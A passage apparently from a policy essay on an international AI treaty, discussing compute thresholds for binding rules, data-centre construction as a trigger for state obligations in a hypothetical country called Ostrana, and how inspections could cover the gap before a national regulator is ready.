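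Stauffacher requires a system to pass both lines before the binding core applies. At the present rate of progress, a system using about 10²⁵ operations could within two years match the abilities that now take 10²⁶, and the core would not cover it however dangerous it was. If either line were enough, the core would cover such a system, but governments would have to settle more disputes over test results. Stauffacher wants regular reviews of the threshold and suggests that the UN's new scientific panel on AI carry them out.

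Construction of a large data centre may be a better trigger for states' duties than training. Scher and colleagues note that a site with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substations and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Suppose Ostrana has no such site when it joins the treaty. It immediately accepts the training limits and the rules on securing weights, and submits a short declaration each year. If it later approves a large data centre, it must have reporting rules, inspectors and an audit system in place before the owner switches on the chips. Chip exporters could enforce this by holding back deliveries until Ostrana had met these requirements.

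The weak point is the short time between approval and opening. A data centre that takes four months to build would be finished long before Ostrana could recruit and train a regulator. An international team would have to carry out inspections until Ostrana's own staff were ready to take over.
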